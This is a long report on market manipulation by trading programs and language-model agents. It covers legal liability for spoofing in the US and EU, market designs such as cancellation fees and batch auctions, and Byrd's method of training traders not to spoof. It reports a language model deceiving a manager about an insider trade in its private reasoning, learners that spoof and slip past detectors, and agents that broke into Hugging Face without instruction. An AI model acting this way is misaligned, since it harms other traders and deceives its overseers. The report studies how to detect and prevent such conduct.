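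Language-model agents are poorly suited to placing spoof orders themselves, because a false order may last less than a second and a model usually needs longer than that to decide. Slower schemes such as a pump-and-dump would suit them better, though a small private account can't move a large company's share price much. An agent could also write a fast trading program to do the spoofing.

### Does it help to know the law?

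GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 can both identify destroying evidence of a violent crime as illegal, but one did it all ten times and the other never did. The difference must therefore come from how OpenAI trained them to act on that information. The experiment by Onyame and colleagues supports this explanation. Training their models on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, reduced the share of team runs with an illegal trade from 68% to 37%.

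For a language model without such training, knowledge of manipulation may do more harm than good. An algorithm that only maximises profit has to discover manipulation by trial and error, in a market that reacts to its orders, and might never succeed. A language model can already describe how manipulation is done and give plausible excuses for it.

A well-trained language model can still recognise a forbidden tactic that nobody thought to penalise in its reward, which a bare profit maximiser can't do. It is hard to say how often the model would then refuse to use the tactic. Tran and Yu come nearest to a direct comparison, since GPT-5.5 traded competitively in the same kind of market where their Q-learning programs traded almost like a cartel. But the Q-learning programs traded that way because of a learning error, and nothing suggests that GPT-5.5 traded competitively because collusion is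 illegal.

Language models also leave better evidence in their written reasoning. Before a Llama model told Amy that its well-timed purchase was based on market trends, it wrote in its private reasoning, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response." A prosecutor would value that sentence as much as the testimony of Michael Coscia's programmer. But written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to behaviour. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

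## Who is responsible when no person intended the manipulation?

Suppose a trading firm trains a program like García Arenas's market maker and rewards it only for profit. Whenever it holds too many shares, the program bids for 600 more, lets the bid expire after a second and sells one share in the order book it has just tilted. Nobody at the firm wrote that sequence or wanted it. In an American court, the firm's lawyers could argue as follows:

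1. Manipulation is illegal only if somebody had a guilty state of mind.
2. The people at the firm had none, because they asked only for profit.
3. The program has no mind that the law recognizes.
4. So nobody has broken the law.

The argument is valid, but American law doesn't always require a guilty mind, and the firm's staff may know more than they admit.

### Does the law always require a guilty mind?

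The firm has its strongest defense under the ban on spoofing in futures, because the ban requires an intent to cancel and the CFTC doesn't treat recklessness as intent. CFTC Rule 180.2, which covers price manipulation, also presupposes someone who can form an intent. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, in LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), note that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but they find it unclear how those precedents apply to a system that posts and withdraws orders by its own logic.

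Other American rules don't require intent. CFTC Rule 180.1 bans manipulative schemes whether the trader uses them intentionally or recklessly, and federal appeals courts read the SEC's Rule 10b-5 the same way. For shares, the SEC can also use section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which forbids practices that deceive buyers. The Supreme Court decided in 1980 that negligence is enough to violate that section. The section might cover the program in the example, because it sells to people who have just seen a misleading bid. It probably wouldn't cover a program that posts misleading offers and then buys cheaply, because the people deceived are sellers.

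Firms registered with the CFTC must also supervise their business diligently, and the agency can penalize a failure to do so without proving manipulation or any other offence. The SEC's equivalent is weaker here because it applies only when a firm fails to supervise "another person" who breaks the law, and a trading program isn't a person.

But the SEC also requires brokers to control the orders they send to exchanges. In 2013 the trading firm Knight Capital paid $12 million for breaking that rule. Its faulty software had sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, so clearly nobody there had intended to send them.

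American regulators can therefore often penalize a firm for carelessness, but it is much harder for them to call the result spoofing or to send anyone to prison for it.

### What did the people at the firm know?

A firm that instructs its algorithm only to make a profit may still be reckless. American courts usually call conduct reckless if it is an extreme departure from ordinary care and creates a danger that the person knew about or could hardly have missed.

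The firm's responsibility would depend largely on how it trained the program. If it used only recordings of past orders, from which a program can't learn to shift the balance of the order book, it could fairly claim to be surprised by what the program later learned in live trading. A firm would have a weaker excuse if it trained its program among simulated traders who follow order-book imbalance and attached no penalty to misleading orders. Each published experiment also makes a firm's claim that it didn't know the risk a little less believable.

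What the firm learns after deployment probably matters more. A program that manipulated at the same rate as García Arenas's cautious market maker in Amazon shares would carry out nearly 12,000 manipulative sequences in one American trading day, and the firm's own records would contain all of them. If a compliance officer asks about the pattern and the managers leave the program running, they can no longer say that they knew nothing, and a jury might infer that they wanted the large bids to expire unfilled. That inference would be weaker if the program also made money when those bids traded, and it wouldn't cover orders from before the managers found out.

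If liability depends on what a firm knew, firms have a reason not to check what their programs are doing. American courts partly deal with this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they thought it very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. But a firm that never thought to check isn't wilfully blind. Unless the law also requires firms to monitor their programs, the firms that monitor them least will find it easiest to defend themselves.

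Knowledge may also be split among a firm's employees. An engineer might know that the reward includes no penalty for misleading orders, while a compliance officer knows only that the orders look odd. In a 1987 case about a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to establish an intent to deceive this way, so the approach may not help much in a fraud case.

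### Can a program's purpose count as intent?

A court might take a program's purpose into account even though the program itself can't be put on trial. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what someone was thinking. Courts routinely infer intent, impute it and sometimes treat it as a legal fiction. They would therefore attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it, without treating the system as a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay propose five factors to help a court decide when to treat a system's conduct as intentional.

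For some trading programs, such a test could be quite precise. An investigator can compare a program's expected future profit if its large bid trades with its expected profit if the bid doesn't. García Arenas made this comparison and found that some market makers with a strong aversion to inventory were better off if the bid didn't trade. On a functional view of intent, such a program places the bid intending that it not trade, which is close to the American idea of spoofing. A large neural network might not contain an expected profit figure, but investigators could still test how it behaves.

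The best argument for this approach is that it treats firms equally. If a human trader spoofs on the job, the employer is generally liable even if the managers didn't know. It would be odd if the firm could escape liability by replacing the trader with a program that does the same thing. But the firm would then be held liable for a purpose that none of its staff had, which seems acceptable for a civil fine but not for a prison sentence.

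The gap in the law is therefore widest for crimes. Peterson and Nolette, in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, think it is only a matter of time before an AI agent commits one. Prosecutors could try to charge the person who built or ran the agent as an accomplice. But an article in the online journal Just Security points out that an accomplice must consciously take part in the wrongdoing, so carelessness isn't enough. Prosecutors failed to convict Jitesh Thakkar, who wrote software for a spoofer, even though in that case a person had intended to spoof.

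### The same program under European law

A European regulator could start with the signal the bid sent instead of anyone's state of mind. The firm showed demand for 600 shares while its program was trying to sell the shares it already had.

The table compares the main rules, assuming that nobody at the firm knew what the program was doing.

| Rule | What the authority has to show | Chance of success |
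|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban (futures) | An intent to cancel the bid | Poor |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 and SEC Rule 10b-5 | A deceptive scheme, used at least recklessly | Depends on how obvious the risk was |
| Section 17(a)(3) (US securities) | A practice that deceived buyers, through negligence or worse | Fair |
| CFTC duty to supervise | A lack of diligent supervision | Fair, if the firm is registered |
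| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12 | An actual or likely misleading signal | Good |

Purpose still matters to some extent under the European rule, because a bid for 600 shares is misleading only if the firm didn't want 600 shares. The regulator could check what the program did when somebody sold to it. The bid looks genuine if the program kept the shares, but if it quickly resold them every time, the firm could hardly say it had wanted them. The regulator could also compare the bid with the largest position the firm's own risk limits allowed.

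European law allows large penalties for manipulation even though it makes manipulation easier to prove. Member states must let their regulators fine companies for it, and the maximum fine must be at least €15 million or 15% of the company's annual turnover.

Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl, researchers at the University of Hamburg, are less confident that existing laws are adequate. They stress that some machine-learning systems are black boxes, meaning that even their builders can't explain particular decisions. They think this undermines two traditional tests of liability, intent and causation. If nobody can explain why a program placed an order, it is harder to show that a certain design choice led to the manipulation.

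The neural network's opacity is a bigger obstacle to blaming an engineer than to fining the firm. An investigator can study the order records to find out whether the large bids misled other traders, without understanding the network. But to show that the engineer was at fault, the investigator would have to trace the tactic to a decision about the reward or the training data, and might fail.

### Should the law stop asking about intent?

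Three of the researchers who simulated benchmark manipulation, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, have worked with the law professor Michael Barr on a different approach. They want to define manipulation by conduct and do more to prevent it. They would also lower the burden of proof and reduce the sanctions to match.

Lower sanctions could still deter manipulation if authorities had to prove only conduct, because they might then penalize more manipulators. For example, suppose a firm can make $1 million by manipulating a market. If authorities have to prove intent and succeed against one manipulator in 20, the fine has to be $20 million to offset the gain. If they have to prove only conduct and succeed against half of manipulators, a $2 million fine is enough.

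A lower burden of proof can also lead to penalties for honest firms. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 firms manipulate the market, and that the conduct test catches five of them but also wrongly condemns 1% of the other 990, or about ten honest firms. At $2 million each, the honest firms would pay about $20 million in total, twice as much as the manipulators. With the old fine of $20 million, they would pay about $200 million. Lowering the burden of proof therefore makes sense only if the sanctions fall too, and even then the error rate has to be very low.

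People who defend the intent requirement worry that honest firms could be punished without it. One interviewee in WatersTechnology's *Spoofing* asks whether a trader who intends to trade 1,000 shares is being deceitful by showing only 100 to avoid moving the price. That trader might be guilty under a rule based only on the impression an order gives. The Seventh Circuit relied on intent for a similar reason in Coscia's case.

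Market makers would be especially at risk of breaking the law if it defined spoofing as, for example, a large offer that a trader withdraws within a second of buying shares. The definition could spare most of them by also requiring a repeated pattern and a big difference in size between the two orders. But a program trained to avoid one precisely defined pattern might learn a similar one that the definition doesn't cover.

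Scopino, whose comparison of pinging to sonar was described earlier, would rely on claims that a firm failed to supervise its programs. The great advantage of this approach is that the CFTC can already bring such claims, as the 2017 Logista settlement showed. A court could then look at a firm's tests, alerts and staffing to judge whether it took reasonable care, and would not have to determine what the program intended.

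Supervision claims have limits too. A firm that trades only its own money may not have to register with the CFTC, and the duty to supervise doesn't apply to unregistered firms. A firm that supervised its program well but still missed a new tactic would have a good defence, and might keep the profit. Reasonable care is also hard to judge until regulators or courts decide which tests a careful firm should run.

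These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters mostly have different penalties in mind. Requiring intent is sensible for a prison sentence, but harder to justify for a moderate fine on a firm that profited from a misleading pattern and could have found it in its own records. Such a firm should at least have to give back the profit.

### The debate in 2026

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk (not the Bank of England's Jonathan Hall), raised the problem in a series of articles in the summer. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) quotes his view that enforcement depends on tracing conduct to people and judging their intent and control. Hall thinks AI agents threaten manipulation law particularly directly, because that law has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market. According to Davis Polk, he wants Congress to act promptly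 rather than leave the answer to trial-and-error enforcement, as it did with cryptocurrency.

Hall returned to the subject in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human instruction. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks how regulators could respond to a similar incident in the securities markets and whether anything can substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

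Manipulation may be a harder case than hacking. An agent that breaks into another company's computers has plainly done something its owner had no right to do, even if nobody intended it. But a bid for 600 shares is legal by itself, and only its purpose or its place in a pattern can make it manipulative. Any substitute for scienter would therefore have to identify the bad patterns without considering anyone's state of mind, which raises the dispute about honest market makers again.

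When a private investor's agent manipulates the market, several parties may share the blame. Robinhood's terms make customers responsible for their agents' trades and say that they assume all the risk. LexBlog expects disputes among the developer who built an agent, the platform that let it trade and the user who authorized it. A contract can divide losses among these parties, but it can't cancel a broker's duties to regulators. Regulators would be reluctant to pursue a customer who had only told an agent to make money, but a customer who read in the agent's log that it was posting orders to mislead others, and let it continue, would have much less excuse.

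The CFTC took up the question on 28 October 2026 at a forum on AI and agentic finance. The CFTC (2026) had announced the forum in September as the first in a series run by its Innovation Task Force. The agenda had two sessions, one on how advanced AI could change derivatives markets and one on agents that trade for market participants. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) lists mainly company speakers, including the heads of Ornn, Architect and Liquid Compute.

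In his speech, CFTC chairman Michael Selig imagined a refrigerator that earns rewards on a holding of the cryptocurrency Ether and spends them on groceries. He asked whether its developer would have to register, who would be responsible for its actions and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), Selig said the current rules assume regulators can identify every participant and its role. He added that agents built on similar models might make correlated trades, and that agents' speed could complicate surveillance. He also saw benefits, such as better risk management for small businesses.

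The refrigerator is a good example of an unidentified trader, but not of the harder problem of intent. The firm with the market-making program is easy to identify, yet its lawyers could argue that nobody there meant to manipulate anything.

Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig promised a "grounded" approach that accounts for the risks and asked the industry for its views. The agenda proposed no new rule, and the CFTC doesn't appear to have proposed one since. Its staff reminded firms in a December 2024 letter that existing requirements apply when they use AI, but the letter didn't explain how to prove intent when a program chose the orders.

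## Which rules, market designs and training methods could prevent it?

The European Union already makes firms test their trading algorithms before they use them. The rules, which Britain kept after leaving, are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. A firm must make sure that a new algorithm behaves as intended, follows the exchange's rules, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working when markets are under stress. It must run most of these tests away from its live systems.

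### Would the tests catch a learned spoofer?

RTS 6 requires a firm to block orders with an unusual price, value or size, and to limit the number of messages it sends. A program like García Arenas's market maker, which bids for 600 shares to tilt the order book, would pass both checks if it bid at the best price and sent a few messages per second. Once a year the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades of the previous six months. The program would pass this test too, because its trading is not disorderly in the usual sense.

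The rule against unintended behaviour is more promising, but it only works if the firm has written down what it intended. If the stated aim is just profit, a program that profits from manipulation is doing what the firm asked for. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms that trade their own money, the FCA praised firms that keep a list of their algorithms with a description of how each should behave. A tester could check a program against a description such as "bids only for as many shares as it wants".

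The FCA found that some firms tested their algorithms on recordings of stressful periods. A recorded market can't react to a false bid, so the bid would seem harmless, although a tester who read the program's orders might still notice the pattern. Some firms also focused on whether an algorithm worked properly and relied mostly on surveillance after trading to catch misconduct. RTS 6 requires such surveillance, but the alerts don't have to be ready until the next trading day, by which time a program like García Arenas's could have tilted the order book thousands of times.

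Firms usually start a new algorithm with small pilot trades, a sensible precaution against runaway trading. But these pilots could fail to reveal that an algorithm has learned to spoof. A program that can't send large orders can't use them to mislead other traders, so the spoofing might appear only after the firm raises the limit on order size.

A better test would put the program in a simulated market whose traders react to the order book. The tester could then check the same things as an investigator, such as whether the program keeps the shares it buys when somebody accepts one of its large orders. The test's reliability would depend on how closely the simulated traders behave like real ones.

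In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, told national regulators that firms should test trading algorithms for abusive practices as well as disorderly trading (ESMA, 2026). It said it is good practice to consider testing again after retraining a machine-learning component, and warned that many small adjustments could add up to a large, untested change. The guidance isn't binding. ESMA also notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't currently treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, so the law's strictest requirements don't apply.

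American rules focus on faulty orders and on the qualifications of the people who design algorithms. The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010, which Knight Capital broke, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. Since 2017, FINRA has required the people mainly responsible for designing share-trading algorithms at its member firms to register and pass a trader's exam. This means someone close to the program knows the law, but that person may not know that the program has learned to spoof. For futures, the CFTC proposed testing requirements in 2015 and withdrew them in 2020 in favour of broad principles for exchanges.

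Honest firms need staff, computers and time for testing. Large firms can spread the expense over more trades, which is one reason RTS 6 takes a firm's size and complexity into account. Retesting would be especially burdensome for a firm whose program retrains every night, since the firm would have to automate the test or retrain the program less often. But testing for misleading orders doesn't make trading more expensive for anyone else, unlike most changes to the market itself.

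### Charging for cancelled orders

A fee on cancelled orders would make false orders cost money even if nobody trades with them. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman note in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* that some researchers have recommended such fees, while others fear that they would discourage market makers or slow a market's recovery from a crash.

Take Ann's false offer of 2,000 shares. In the earlier example it saved her 14 cents on average, and she lost $20 if someone bought all the shares. If *q* is the chance of that accident and *c* is the fee in dollars per cancelled share, her expected profit is

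0.14 − 20*q* − 2,000*c*(1 − *q*).

With a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident, a fee of about 0.006 cents per share wipes out the profit.

An honest market maker would also pay the fee. The SEC counted 9.8 cancellations per trade among orders at the best prices. If every order is for 100 shares, the market maker cancels 980 shares for each 100 it trades and pays about six cents in fees. It earns half the two-cent spread on each share traded, or $1 in total, so it could recover the fee by widening the spread slightly.

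But some spoofers gain much more than Ann. A false offer of the same size might save someone a cent a share on 1,000 shares.

| | Ann | More successful spoofer |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain before accidents and fees | $0.14 | $10 |
| Fee per cancelled share that removes the profit | 0.006 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Market maker's cost per 100 shares traded | $0.06 | $4.90 |
| Spread that would cover this cost | 2.12 cents | 11.8 cents |

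At the higher fee, a pension fund that buys 100,000 shares would pay about $4,900 more because of the wider spread. If market makers left instead, the order book would thin, and Gu and colleagues found that spoofing is most profitable in illiquid markets. The fee could therefore bring back some of the problem it was meant to solve.

France introduced a tax on some high-speed cancellations in 2012 and Italy followed in 2013, but both exempted market makers. Exempting them keeps spreads narrow, but it would also exempt García Arenas's program, which is a market maker. A small fee on everyone might work better against learned spoofing than against spoofing by people. In the two-second Apple example, the program gained only about 0.08 cents from each false order, so almost any fee would have made the tactic unprofitable.

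### Slowing the market down

A minimum resting time would stop traders from cancelling an order until it had been in the book for, say, a second. This would increase the chance that somebody trades with a false order. In a sell-heavy book, a small order to sell Apple shares at the ask had a 10.5% chance of trading within a second. If the buyer took just 200 of Ann's 2,000 shares whenever her order traded, and each share cost her a cent to replace, she would lose 21 cents on average and save only 14.

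A rule requiring orders to stay open for at least one second would have affected more than 99% of Michael Coscia's large orders. But about 35% of other high-frequency traders' orders also lasted no more than a second, and market makers need to cancel quickly when news arrives. If they had to wait, they would charge wider spreads to cover their losses. In 2012 the European Parliament supported a minimum of half a second, but the proposal didn't become law.

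Speed bumps are much shorter delays. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second so that the fastest traders can't exploit outdated prices. This delay does little to prevent spoofing, since Coscia's cycle of orders took nearly 2,000 times as long. A speed bump that delays only traders who want to accept posted orders could even help spoofers by giving them more time to withdraw false orders.

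Batch auctions are a more thorough change. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at a single price. If the exchange keeps the orders secret until the auction, a false order that Ann cancels before then misleads nobody. The order can influence other traders only if it stays in place for at least one auction, in which it might trade. Ann could still reduce that risk by setting its price slightly away from the market.

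Batch auctions would make honest traders wait for each auction, which matters most to those who buy in one market and sell in another at the same time. The usual argument for these auctions is that they end wasteful races between fast traders. They could plausibly reduce spoofing too, but this effect has been studied much less.

### Hiding the best prices

Wang and colleagues studied an exchange that hides the orders at the best few prices on each side. In the small order book described at the start, hiding one level on each side would conceal the orders at $10.00 and $10.02, though they could still trade. Other traders would see a best bid of $9.99 and a best ask of $10.03. To display a false bid without anyone trading with it, a spoofer would have to place it at $9.98, where it has less influence on the price.

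Their simulated market extended the one in which Wang and Wellman had studied spoofing, with 64 ordinary traders and one manipulator. The manipulator bought cheaply at the start, kept a false bid for 200 shares just below the best visible bid, and then sold. The researchers simulated three markets that differed in how much the share's value changed and how well traders could observe it. They ran each market with zero, one, two or four hidden levels, and in each case the traders and the manipulator could adapt to one another.

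Hiding prices reduced the manipulator's effect on the market and in some cases made spoofing unprofitable. In the two markets where the share's value changed less, ordinary traders were better off with one or two hidden levels than with an open book. In the third market, where the value changed a lot, they were worse off because orders were often out of date by the time they became visible. With four hidden levels, far fewer traders found it worthwhile to learn from the book. The study also tested spoofers that searched for the hidden prices, but the effort and risk outweighed the gains.

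The Korean evidence described earlier also suggests that what an exchange discloses affects how attractive spoofing is. But hiding the best prices would be a drastic step for a stock exchange, because dark pools, brokers and investors all rely on them. American rules require exchanges to publish their best bids and offers, so those rules would have to change first. Hiding prices would also not prevent pump-and-dumps or benchmark manipulation, which use real trades.

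### Teaching a program not to spoof

It might be simpler to train the program differently. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) imagines a developer who wants a trading program to make money without breaking the law. The developer can't just ban certain actions, because no single order in a spoof is forbidden on its own. Byrd therefore trained a second program to recognize spoofing and used it to guide the first.

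The simulated market had 1,000 traders who relied on their own valuations and ten fast traders who predicted prices from order-book imbalance. Byrd added a scripted spoofer that bought shares, placed false bids just below the best bid, waited for others to push up the price, then sold and cancelled the bids. The spoofer made money at the expense of the fast traders. The valuation traders gained slightly, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them.

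Byrd then cut each trader's activity into sequences of 20 actions. This produced about 2.6 million sequences, 84,666 of them from the spoofer. A neural network, the recogniser, learned to give each sequence a score between 0 (honest) and 1 (spoofing). On roughly 520,000 sequences it hadn't seen in training, it missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 honest ones.

It needed only two pieces of information about each action: whether the trader was placing or cancelling an order, and whether the order was to buy or sell. The first was almost enough by itself, which suggests that honest traders in the simulation cancelled orders very differently from the spoofer. Detection would be much harder on a real exchange, where market makers cancel nearly all their orders.

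Next, Byrd replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning program whose reward was its profit minus a small penalty for each message. It could buy at once, bid below the market, refresh that bid, cancel, sell or do nothing. It learned to spoof without being told to. A version that could only buy at once, sell or wait made a small profit without spoofing.

Byrd tried two ways of guiding the unrestricted learner. If *g* is the recogniser's score, the first method reduces the reward *r* from a profitable sale to

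*r*′ = *r*(1 − *g*).

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 therefore counts as only $100.

The second method changes how the program chooses its next action. Normally, the chance of choosing an action is proportional to *e*^*Q*, where *Q* is the action's estimated value. Byrd replaced *Q* with *Q*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the score that the program's recent history would receive if it took that action. Suppose two actions have values of 2 and 1, so the program picks the first 73% of the time. If the recogniser gives the first action a score of 0.9 and the second a score of 0, this drops to 31%. (The formula has an odd side effect. If an action's value is negative, a high score makes the program more likely to choose it.)

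The table shows average results per simulated day. The last column is the average for each order-book trader except the fastest one.

| Trader | Recogniser's score | Trader's profit | Result for each order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unguided learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
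| Learner with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

(The unguided learner's profit is for bids of 2,500 shares. With bids of 1,500 shares it earned $120,997.)

Guidance cut the score by at least 90% and the program's profit by about two-thirds. It also removed the unguided learner's rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when false bids traded by accident. Byrd concludes that the guided programs earned respectable profits without learning to spoof.

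The last column gives some reason to doubt that. The guided learners earned about 40 times as much as the honest rules, and the order-book traders, whom false bids mislead, lost about 50 times as much. The guided learners may still have been misleading them in ways that the recogniser scored as honest. Or perhaps they simply bought more cheaply, because they could bid below the market and the honest rules never did. Byrd could have checked by counting how often the bids traded, or by replacing the order-book traders with ones who ignored the book.

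The penalty may also be too small to deter spoofing. At the unguided learner's average score, the first method would leave that learner with about a quarter of its reward, or $15,000 a day, compared with the restricted learner's $405. Going by these averages, spoofing would be less rewarding than restricted trading only at a score above 0.993. The score may well have been that high at the moment of sale, but the study reports only averages.

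In *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, Warlick (2024) repeated part of the experiment, replacing Byrd's simple table of values with a neural network that could use exact prices instead of a few yes-or-no conditions. The network also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, but it often found a profitable strategy that didn't involve spoofing. Warlick thinks this is because the network was better at finding hidden patterns in the market. If that's right, more capable programs may have less need to spoof, though a student's summer project in one simulated market is weak evidence. Warlick also found that detection takes far more computing when several programs might be working together.

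### When the penalty covers only known patterns

Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only discourage behaviour that the recogniser can identify. This limit matters more in training than in surveillance. A surveillance system that catches 99% of spoofing is very useful, since most human spoofers don't know which 1% it misses. A learning program tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever earns the most after the penalty. If a variation in that 1% is profitable, training pushes the program towards it, even though nobody asked it to avoid detection.

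The penalty may still help in that case. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites simulations in which spoofing that had adapted to better detectors moved prices less, but it cautions that more sophisticated tactics could still emerge.

Byrd recommends using several recognisers at once and suggests that regulators could require firms to do so. Firms should also keep at least one recogniser out of training, because if a program learns to satisfy all of them, a low score no longer shows that its trading is honest. A regulator that gave firms its own detector to train against would have the same problem.

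A recogniser can also be too sensitive. If it mistakes a market-making program's normal quote updates for spoofing, the program will learn to leave outdated quotes in the book and lose money on them.

Some safeguards don't depend on recognizing a pattern. A firm could forbid its program to bid for more shares than it is allowed to hold, which would stop a program with a limit of five shares from bidding for 600. This rule would have little effect on an honest program, but it wouldn't restrain a firm with enough capital to hold large positions. A stronger penalty for holding inventory can also remove the incentive to spoof, as García Arenas's model implies, but the program would then provide less liquidity.

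A firm could also change the program's reward. Tsaknaki and colleagues connect learned manipulation with reward misspecification, where the reward doesn't fully capture what the designer wants. In a simulator, the firm could run the same moment twice with the same random numbers, once with the program's large bid and once without it. If the program's next sale earned more only because the bid had unbalanced the order book, the firm could leave the extra profit out of the reward. This would apply to false orders of any shape, including ones that no recogniser has been trained on.

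The method would need at least twice as much computing and a simulator whose traders react realistically. It would also be hard to apply to real purchases, because an honest investor's trades move prices too. And it wouldn't stop programs from colluding by holding back, since there would be no false order to remove.
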